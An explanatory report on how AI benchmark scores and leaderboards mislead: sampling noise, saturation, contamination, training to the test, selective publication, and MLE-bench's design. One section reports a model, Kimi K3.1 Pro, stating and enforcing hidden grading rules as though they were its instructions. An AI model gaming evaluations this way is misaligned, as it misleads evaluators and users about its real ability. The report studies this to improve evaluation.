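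Luck often contributes to the top score. If four equally capable models were scored on the index under these assumptions, the highest would finish about 0.8 points ahead of the second on average. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by about one point in version 5.0, only slightly more than that average.

### What a high average can hide

On a nearly saturated test, a different scoring rule can sometimes show differences between models that the average score does not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

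The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. They scored each question 1 if the model got it right on all six tries, 1/3 if it missed once, and 1/15 if it missed twice, then multiplied the scores for the four questions. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

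| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% ± 1.5 | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% ± 1.5 | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% ± 1.5 | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% ± 1.6 | 83.4% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% ± 1.7 | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9th) | 93.4% ± 2.2 | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (12th) | 91.2% ± 2.6 | 63.0% ± 7.6 |

The stricter score separates the models better, though by less than the wider range of scores suggests. Among the top five, the range grows from 2.2 to 11.9 percentage points, but the margins of error also become more than three times as wide. The order of the models in second, third and fourth place is still uncertain.

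The repeated tries also show whether a model fails the same questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra would get at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so its result on a question almost never changes between tries. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures are 94.2% and 87.8%. Astra's users can learn which kinds of question to avoid, but some of Opus's mistakes are on questions it usually gets right.

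Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the Epoch index, but here they are 19 percentage points apart. Refusals, truncated answers and software errors account for about three of those points. Much of the rest comes from images. On the visual families, Astra's consistency score was 90% and Fable's was 62%. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors. The Artificial Analysis index is mostly text, so it would show little of this weakness.

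The results don't show how often these models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the single-try score of any model in the table. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure whether people would repeatedly answer all the variants correctly, so it is unclear whether 86% is better or worse than human consistency.

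Most tests in Artificial Analysis's main index use the average over attempts, but its separate AA-AnalystAgent test requires a model to be correct on all five attempts.

### How to read a small gap

In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, it is reasonable to treat two models as tied if they are less than three points apart, which is twice the estimated standard error of the difference. Luck with the tasks is unlikely to explain a gap above about four points, even if the two models' errors are unrelated. By this rule, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied in version 5.0, but Claude Fable 5.2's seven-point lead over Opus is probably real. The rule covers only sampling error, and different weights could still reverse the order of two models that are further apart.

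For the Epoch index, comparing two models directly would be better than requiring a fixed gap in points between them. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new method allows this. The standard fit produces 4,000 plausible sets of values. If one model is ahead of another in 2,800 of them, the probability that it is more capable is 70%, provided that the method's assumptions hold. Without that calculation, it is safer not to rank models at the top of the index that are less than about three points apart.

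Some leaderboards already show ties. AI Stupid Level (2026), which retests models every few hours, ranks models equally when the gap between them is smaller than its tests can measure. On December 2, 2026, it listed Claude Fable 5.1 as joint first of 28 models, with a score of 93 ± 2.2.

A fixed cut-off for meaningful gaps between models can be misleading if it ignores the number of questions. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 158 benchmarks and counted a gap between two models as meaningful if it exceeded 2% of the range of scores on that benchmark. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so on a single run one additional correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points and always passes the cut-off. Zhu and colleagues also warn that small gaps among the best models often come from statistical noise.

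### How long benchmarks last

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A benchmark's slope explains much of the variation in that time. Raising a score from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 / slope index points, which is 21 points for ARC-AGI and 55 for WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they would cross that range in about 18 months on ARC-AGI and nearly four years on WeirdML.

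The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted about a year:

- GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 32%, according to Epoch AI.
- Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.
- GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September, according to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- By late November, the best score was 100%.

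The first two results imply a slope of about 0.3. At that slope, rising from 10% to 90% would take about 15 index points, or just over a year.

Humanity's Last Exam was a response to the saturation of an earlier benchmark, MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, which made it hard to measure the best ones. When the new exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% (University of Sydney, 2026). Gemini 3, released that November, scored 48.4% (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*).

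Part of that rise may be due to how the creators chose the questions. They rejected any question that a leading model of the time could answer, which guaranteed low scores at first. The models had probably failed some of the remaining questions by bad luck, so later scores would have risen a little even without better models.

Models lose first place faster than benchmarks saturate. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models when it came out in December 2025. Less than a year later it ranked 44th of 242, tied with eight other models.

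## Leaked test questions, training to the benchmark and selective submission

Sampling error can make a score too high or too low, and adding tasks or runs reduces that error. Some scores are too high for reasons that extra runs can't correct.

| Cause | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test questions, answers or hidden grading rules get into the training data | The model writes out test material that was not in its prompt |
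| Training to the benchmark | The developer trains the model on similar tasks or tunes it to the test's format | The score falls on altered or new tasks that are no harder |
| Selective submission | The developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result | Records of unpublished attempts, or a score that sinks in later tests |

A lower score on new tasks doesn't show whether a model had seen leaked test questions or had been trained to the benchmark, because its score would fall in either case.

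### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests check whether the model's change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

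The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why models still failed, engineers examined 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, couldn't solve reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, based on a bug report. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the report, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

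That makes 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 are impossible and the other 418 are sound, a model that has never seen the solutions can score at most about 84%. The best score on Epoch AI's site is 83%, just below that limit. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the task didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework involved, had added this setting around version 4.1. A model can also guess an unstated requirement, so recall may not explain all 31.

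OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems, and in one case Gemini needed only the problem's ID. This shows that the models had seen part of the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a competitive motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. However, OpenAI's own model also recited solutions.

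OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because no model had reproduced a complete fix from it word for word. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same switch for a public dashboard of AI progress. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

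A score of 80.3% is suspicious if only about 70% of the tasks are sound. Another 4% to 9%, depending on who counted, have tests that let incomplete work pass, which brings the total to at most about 79%. The top model therefore probably passed some tasks whose tests went beyond the instructions or contradicted them. It may have guessed what those tests required, or it may have seen the answers.

### Base models that recite test questions

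Contamination can begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. This stage produces a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks.

The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models often continue with more questions in the same format, which the researchers compared with the rest of the test set. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any answer options and the correct answer, and none of this was in the prompt. They ignored only differences in capitalization and spacing.

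ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems with their official solutions. After solving one problem, it wrote out the next four in order, including the original misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA (graduate-level science). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval but little of most other benchmarks. The DeepSeek and Tencent models each reproduced less than 10% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA or GPQA.

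The researchers counted every answer to a leaked question as wrong and recalculated each average to see how much the scores depended on those questions. The last column below instead excludes the leaked questions, dividing the remaining correct answers by the remaining questions on each benchmark. Its values are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out |
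|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | About 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | About 80 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 | About 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | About 78 |

Marking leaked questions wrong moves ERNIE from first to last, but it also penalises ERNIE for questions it could have solved anyway. With 80% of GSM8K marked wrong, no model could score above 20%. ERNIE scored 17%, so it solved about 86% of the questions it hadn't recited, roughly the same share as the DeepSeek and Tencent models.

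ERNIE stays in first place when the leaked questions are left out, but this result probably still overstates its ability, because a model that can recite most of a test set has probably seen the rest as well. On GPQA, ERNIE's lead of eight percentage points disappears without the leaked questions. The paper therefore gives very strong evidence that ERNIE's training data contained test questions, but much weaker evidence that ERNIE is the worst of the four. New questions would be needed to settle its rank.

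The DeepSeek and Tencent models lose only 1.5 and 1.3 points when leaked questions count as wrong, and about a third of that loss comes from WinoGrande. That benchmark consists of pairs of almost identical sentences, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. Between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande counts as leaked for each of the four models, but the researchers don't treat these matches as evidence of contamination.

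### Hidden grading rules in an agent's reasoning

Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Agents in this benchmark see a task's instructions but not the tests that grade their work. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the rule.

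*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which reports these results, also repeated part of the study. An AI judge found possible hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

Some of these matches could be good guesses. In a task on writing harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, but a music textbook would give similar ranges. The match in a task about radioactivity in food is harder to explain. K3.1 Pro considered an additional correction to its calculation, then rejected it, citing a prohibition in its instructions. The task contains no such prohibition, and the answer without the correction fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

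The results don't show how the model learned the rules. Its training data may have included the test files, or Moonshot may have trained it by trial and error on the tasks. Terminal-Bench describes version 4.0 as an update that repaired some tasks and removed saturated ones, so many of its tasks were probably available before K3.1 Pro's release.

Independent testing doesn't detect this problem. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives Moonshot's reported score as 65.7%, and Artificial Analysis measured 67%. The agreement shows that Moonshot reported its result accurately, but a model that has learned the hidden rules can use them no matter who runs the test.

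### Scores that fall on altered or new tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests whether agents can adapt when familiar coding tasks change slightly. It takes 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, alters the requirements or the starting code, and updates the tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 83.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

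Contamination is a less obvious explanation here than it was for SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the public projects, so the tasks didn't come from code that was already online. The results could be explained by training to the benchmark, but also by the altered tasks being harder. The two models' scores fell by similar amounts, which doesn't show which explanation is right, and with 89 tasks the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be chance. Kimi also stayed ahead on the altered tasks. A better test would include skilled programmers, or a model that had not trained on anything like DeepSWE, to see whether they also did worse on the altered tasks.

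Comparing several models is more informative, because a harder test should affect all of them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
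| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

The new tasks are harder, since their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. But if difficulty were the only change, the S-shaped formula behind the Epoch index would predict an equal loss of log-odds for every model. With the same loss as Opus 5.5, SWE-2 would have fallen from 50% to about 41%, but it fell to 24%. A steeper slope in the formula could widen the gaps between models but couldn't move SWE-2 from third place to last. The weaker results may come from training that suited the old version too closely, or from real differences in skill, because the new version covers more kinds of work, including security fixes and performance improvements.

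The clearest evidence that training to a benchmark can raise scores comes from an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data with different shares of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. As the Arena share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks barely benefited.

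LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI judge decides the results on ArenaHard, whereas people vote in the Arena. Singh and colleagues note that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but that correlation comes from comparing different models and may be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena data.

### Publishing the best of many versions

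Developers can also gain points without changing how they train a model. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google tested ten between January and March. The site published scores only for versions that the developer released.

Suppose that a developer tests N versions that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the developer picks the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve,

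expected best score = true score + c(N) × standard error

c(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that an error is below x. The formula averages over every possible value x of the largest error. Any of the N versions could have the largest error, and the other N − 1 errors must then be below it. For ten versions, c is 1.54, so the top-scoring one is expected to score about 1.5 standard errors above its true value.

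| Versions tested | c(N) | Expected excess if the standard error is 11 | Expected excess if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11. LMArena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is true, but a developer can still gain from the noise by keeping the higher score.

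The size of the advantage is in dispute. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten versions. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a spread of about 27, more than twice the standard error in the Aya test, so noise of that size can't explain the gain alone. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This fits the formula if the standard error is 5, which is plausible with that many votes.

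Real versions also differ in quality, so a developer that picks the better of two releases a better model, at least by the taste of Arena voters. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. The ranking is still unfair to a company that submits only one version, though LMArena says any company may test as many versions as the site has capacity for. Singh and colleagues have a stake in this, since several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

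LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new visitors vote, but it shrinks slowly if the old votes still count. An excess of 11 points from 3,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points after another 2,000, because 3,000 of the 5,000 votes would come from the period that produced the excess. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to mark the score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the site's first replies on social media didn't address the selective publication of scores.

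If a developer uses a fixed benchmark to choose between versions of a model and Artificial Analysis then tests the chosen version on the same tasks, the new attempts remove the luck from individual attempts, but not the luck from the version happening to suit those particular tasks.

### How much inflation reaches an index

In a weighted average, an inflated test score raises the index by the amount of inflation multiplied by the test's weight. If contamination adds 15 percentage points to a model's score on a test with a 10% weight, the model gains 1.5 index points, which is more than the gap between first and second place in version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. The two terminal benchmarks, whose tasks are public, have a combined weight of 25%. The same inflation on both would add 3.75 index points, enough to turn a tie into an apparently clear lead.

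The replication found signs of hidden rules in 14% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ordinary attempts. If Kimi would have failed all of those tasks without the rules, its Terminal-Bench score would fall from 67% to about 53%, and its index total by 1.4 points. This is a rough upper estimate. The loss could be smaller, because Kimi might have passed some of those tasks anyway, or larger, because a model can use a rule without stating it. The change in the total would hardly matter, since Kimi was already 12 points behind the leader. But on Terminal-Bench Kimi would fall behind GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59%, and lose first place, so a company choosing an agent for command-line work should give Kimi's lead less weight than the score suggests.

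In the Epoch index, the effect of a falsely raised score depends on the test's slope and the model's starting score. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, a false rise from 60% to 75% makes a model look 3.3 index points more capable, judged by that test alone, while a false rise from 80% to 95% adds 7.4. The model's other scores dilute the error. As with selective reporting, the ranking is distorted most when some models gain more than others, as happened among the four base models.

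### Private, new and altered tests

Private questions are the most direct protection against contamination, but the evaluator must send them to the model, and a developer that runs its own model can record them. Singh and colleagues note that such developers can collect every prompt their models receive on Chatbot Arena. Secrecy also makes a benchmark's faults harder to find. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro depended on access to the tasks and tests, which outsiders don't have when a benchmark is private.

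Private tests can also put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, give the example of MedHELM, a medical leaderboard with 14 private benchmarks, 7 that require permission and 14 public ones. Its organisers choose which models to test, so small laboratories may struggle to get recognition. A mixture of private and public tests, which Scale Labs also uses, is a reasonable compromise because a model that does much better on the public part is worth investigating.

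New questions protect against contamination only until they leak, and they are less effective against training to the format. They also make progress harder to measure, since a new set is rarely exactly as difficult as the old one. For a benchmark built from public material, such as MLE-bench with its Kaggle competitions, replacing the questions would mean building a new benchmark. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test files and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find the files and remove them from training data. Both measures require developers to cooperate.

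Altered tasks take less work to make than new ones and can reveal both contamination and training to the benchmark. They work best if people, or models not trained on the benchmark, find them no harder than the originals. Once published, the altered tasks can also be used for training, so their makers need to keep producing more.

None of these remedies prevents a developer from testing many versions and hiding the worst results. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. With three versions, luck would be expected to raise the best score by 0.85 standard errors, compared with 2.0 with 27 versions.

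Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, with the results of task audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Such a second score would have shown readers that ERNIE's eight-point lead on GPQA came from questions it could recite.

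## How MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, tests whether an AI agent can build a machine-learning model on its own. The agent receives a prediction problem and a dataset, writes code, trains a model and submits predictions. The problems come from Kaggle, where people compete to make the most accurate predictions. Because Kaggle publishes its final rankings, MLE-bench can compare an agent's result with those of human teams.

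### How OpenAI chose the competitions

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-BENCH*, narrowed 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions to 75. They first excluded community competitions, which are vetted less rigorously, leaving 586. They screened those by hand, and at least two machine-learning engineers checked each competition in the final set. A competition had to require skills that engineers use today, have a clear description, and accept predictions as a simple table that a program can grade locally. They also avoided datasets that are popular outside Kaggle, to reduce the risk of contamination.

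MLE-bench sorts its 75 competitions into three tiers based on estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution today, excluding the time to train models.

| Tier | Estimated time | Competitions | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 | 29% |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 | 51% |
| High | Over 10 hours | 15 | 20% |

Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues usually set aside 10% of the public training data as a new test set and gave the agent the other 90%. To check that the new test set resembled the original, they confirmed that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on both.

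Some of the new test sets are tiny. A competition on finding structures in kidney images had only eight labelled images, so the agent gets five and the test uses three. A competition on detecting ink in ancient scrolls had three labelled samples, and the test uses one. One unusual image can therefore decide whether an agent wins a medal.

The recommended set-up gives an agent 24 hours per competition on a machine with one Nvidia A10, a modest graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. One pass through the benchmark takes up to 1,800 GPU hours, and the maintainers ask for at least three passes.

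### From a task description to a medal

A group of British universities ran one of the medium-tier competitions in 2019, with $30,000 in prizes. Entrants had to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. Chemists can calculate this from quantum mechanics, but it takes days or weeks per molecule, so they wanted a faster method.

The agent starts with a text file that describes the problem. A training table lists pairs of atoms, with each pair's molecule, type of interaction and interaction strength, called the scalar coupling constant. A test table lists other pairs without the strengths. According to the description, further files give the position of every atom in every molecule. An agent might calculate the distances between atoms, train a model to predict the strengths from them, and apply the model to the test pairs. It then saves a file with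 one prediction for each pair in the test table.

While it works, the agent can run a local program that checks whether its file has the right format but doesn't give a score. The rules forbid the agent to fill in predictions from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions.

When the run ends, the grader compares the predictions with the hidden answers. For this competition,

score = (1/T) × Σ ln(average error for interaction type t)

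where T is the number of interaction types, Σ means the sum over all of them, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. An average error of 0.1 on every type gives a score of −2.30, and halving every error gives −3.00. The logarithm makes a 1% reduction in error count equally for each type, however large the errors on that type are.

The grader then works out where this score would have placed on Kaggle's final leaderboard. MLE-bench uses Kaggle's medal thresholds, which depend on how many teams took part.

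| Teams in the competition | Places that earn at least bronze | Places that earn at least silver | Places that earn gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | First 10 |
| 250 to 999 | First 100 | First 50 | First 10, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | First 10, plus one for every 500 teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, a score in the top 200 would earn bronze, one in the top 100 silver, and one in the top 14 gold. Chan and colleagues write that the thresholds vary so that a medal reflects a similar achievement in every competition, but this is only roughly true. An agent that beats 70% of the teams wins bronze in a field of 200 and no medal in a field of 2,000, though a large field may contain more casual entrants.

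The medal rate counts a gold medal the same as a bronze one. A rate of 100% would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions by October 2024.

### Whether the human comparison is fair

The human teams had several advantages over the agents. They often had weeks or months instead of 24 hours, and they could train on all the public data. In many competitions they could also submit up to five times a day and see a score each time.

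The competitions go back more than a decade, so agents can use software and pre-trained models that didn't exist when the human teams competed. The underlying model's training data may also include the winners' explanations of how they won. In slides for a 2025 conference, Chan and colleagues concede that comparisons with the human results are "not apples-to-apples".

The mix of medals suggests that the newer technology affects the results. In a competition with 2,000 teams, 7% of the human medals would be gold. But when Chan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, 56% of its medals were gold (9.4% of attempts won gold, 4.1% silver and 3.4% bronze). Gold requires beating nearly everyone, while silver and bronze each cover a wider range of ranks, so an agent about as good as a strong human team should often win those instead. Newer tools could explain the high share of golds by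 making an old problem easy. Crowded leaderboards could also explain it, because a tiny improvement there can move an agent past hundreds of teams.

The early agents also won medals mainly in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022, and struggled with later ones. This could be because the agents used newer tools that only the later teams also had. However, the later competitions were often harder, and the models had probably seen less about them in training.

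The medal thresholds are therefore more useful for comparing agents with one another than for showing that an agent would have beaten the human teams. Two agents that attempt the same test set under the same conditions face the same threshold, so an old or badly matched leaderboard affects both.

### The original experiments

Chan and colleagues first compared three harnesses, all running GPT-4o. AIDE was designed for Kaggle competitions and keeps drafting and improving solutions in a branching search, while OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose. They then tried other models in AIDE, which had performed best. The margins in the table are one standard error and cover only the variation between runs.

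| Harness | Underlying model | Valid submissions | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% ± 1.1 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% ± 0.5 |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 7.6% ± 1.8 |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 3.0% ± 1.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 4.4% ± 1.4 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 0.8% ± 0.5 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, as several entries from early 2026 have medal rates above 60%. But they show how much the harness matters, since GPT-4o's medal rate ranged from 0.8% to 8.7% depending on the harness. OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until it ran out of time or attempts.

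Much of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o came from making valid submissions more often. About 20% of its valid submissions won medals, compared with 16% of GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o had made valid submissions as often as o1-preview, and the additional ones had won medals at the same rate as its others, its overall medal rate would have been about 13%, closing roughly half of the gap between the two models.

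#### More attempts

The researchers also counted how often an agent wins at least one medal in k attempts at a competition, a measure called pass@k. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them win medals, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the probability that none of the k chosen attempts won a medal. For an agent that wins in 4 of 16 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 96%. MLE-bench averages the result over all competitions.

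With eight attempts, o1-preview's rate doubled from 16.9% to 34.1%. If its chance of success had been 16.9% in every competition, eight independent attempts would have raised the rate to about 77%. The smaller increase means its successes were concentrated in certain competitions, and it failed every time, or nearly every time, in most of the others.

Someone who runs an agent eight times has to pick a submission without seeing the hidden answers. This is difficult, although according to the conference slides people can simply run many attempts and choose the best. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) made independent attempts with a newer model, GLM 5.2, and selected the one that scored best on the agent's own validation data. On average, it ranked nearly seven percentile points below the actual best attempt. A pass@8 figure is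 therefore an upper limit on what a user would get from eight attempts.

#### More time and hardware

Extending the time limit from 24 to 100 hours raised GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. Most of its medals came early. The count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with one it wrongly rated as better.

Changing the hardware made no clear difference to GPT-4o's results. It won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The researchers read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second one. The result reflects GPT-4o's limits more than the benchmark's, since a more capable agent could use a faster machine to train larger models or test more ideas.

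### Checks for memorised solutions

Kaggle's competitions and many of the winning solutions are public, so Chan and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4o was relying on memory. They measured how well its base model predicted the text of each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions whose text was most predictable.

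MLE-bench also reports results with all 75 descriptions rewritten to remove the competition's name, references to Kaggle and unnecessary details. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This is reassuring, but it isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o gained nothing from recognising the competitions. The rewritten molecule task keeps distinctive file and column names, such as "scalar_coupling_constant", so a model that knew the competition could still recognise it. The standard errors also allow for a difference of about two percentage points, or about a quarter of GPT-4o's medals.

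To look for copied code, the researchers compared each medal-winning submission with up to 50 of the top public notebooks from the same competition. None exceeded their 60% similarity threshold for review. A second tool used GPT-4o mini to look for broken rules. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's winning submissions as written by hand, but human reviewers found that all of these flags were wrong.

None of these checks can detect an agent that writes its own code around a winning idea it remembers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no guarantees about later models. They suggest regularly adding new Kaggle competitions to limit contamination.

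### What the Lite version hides

Because the full benchmark is expensive, its creators also offer MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 low-tier competitions. It has 158 GB of data instead of 3.3 TB, and one pass takes at most 528 GPU hours. The overall medal rate combines the three tiers according to their size:

overall rate = (22 × low + 38 × medium + 15 × high) / 75

A gain of ten percentage points on the medium tier raises the overall rate by 5.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the low tier and 2.0 for the high tier. Three entries on the official leaderboard have the same Lite score but very different overall results. The numbers in brackets are average medals per run.

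| Agent and model | Low (Lite) | Medium | High | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 68.18% (15) | 21.05% (8) | 22.22% (3.3) | 35.11% |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.18% (15) | 34.21% (13) | 33.33% (5) | 44.00% |
| Leeroo, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.18% (15) | 44.74% (17) | 40.00% (6) | 50.67% |

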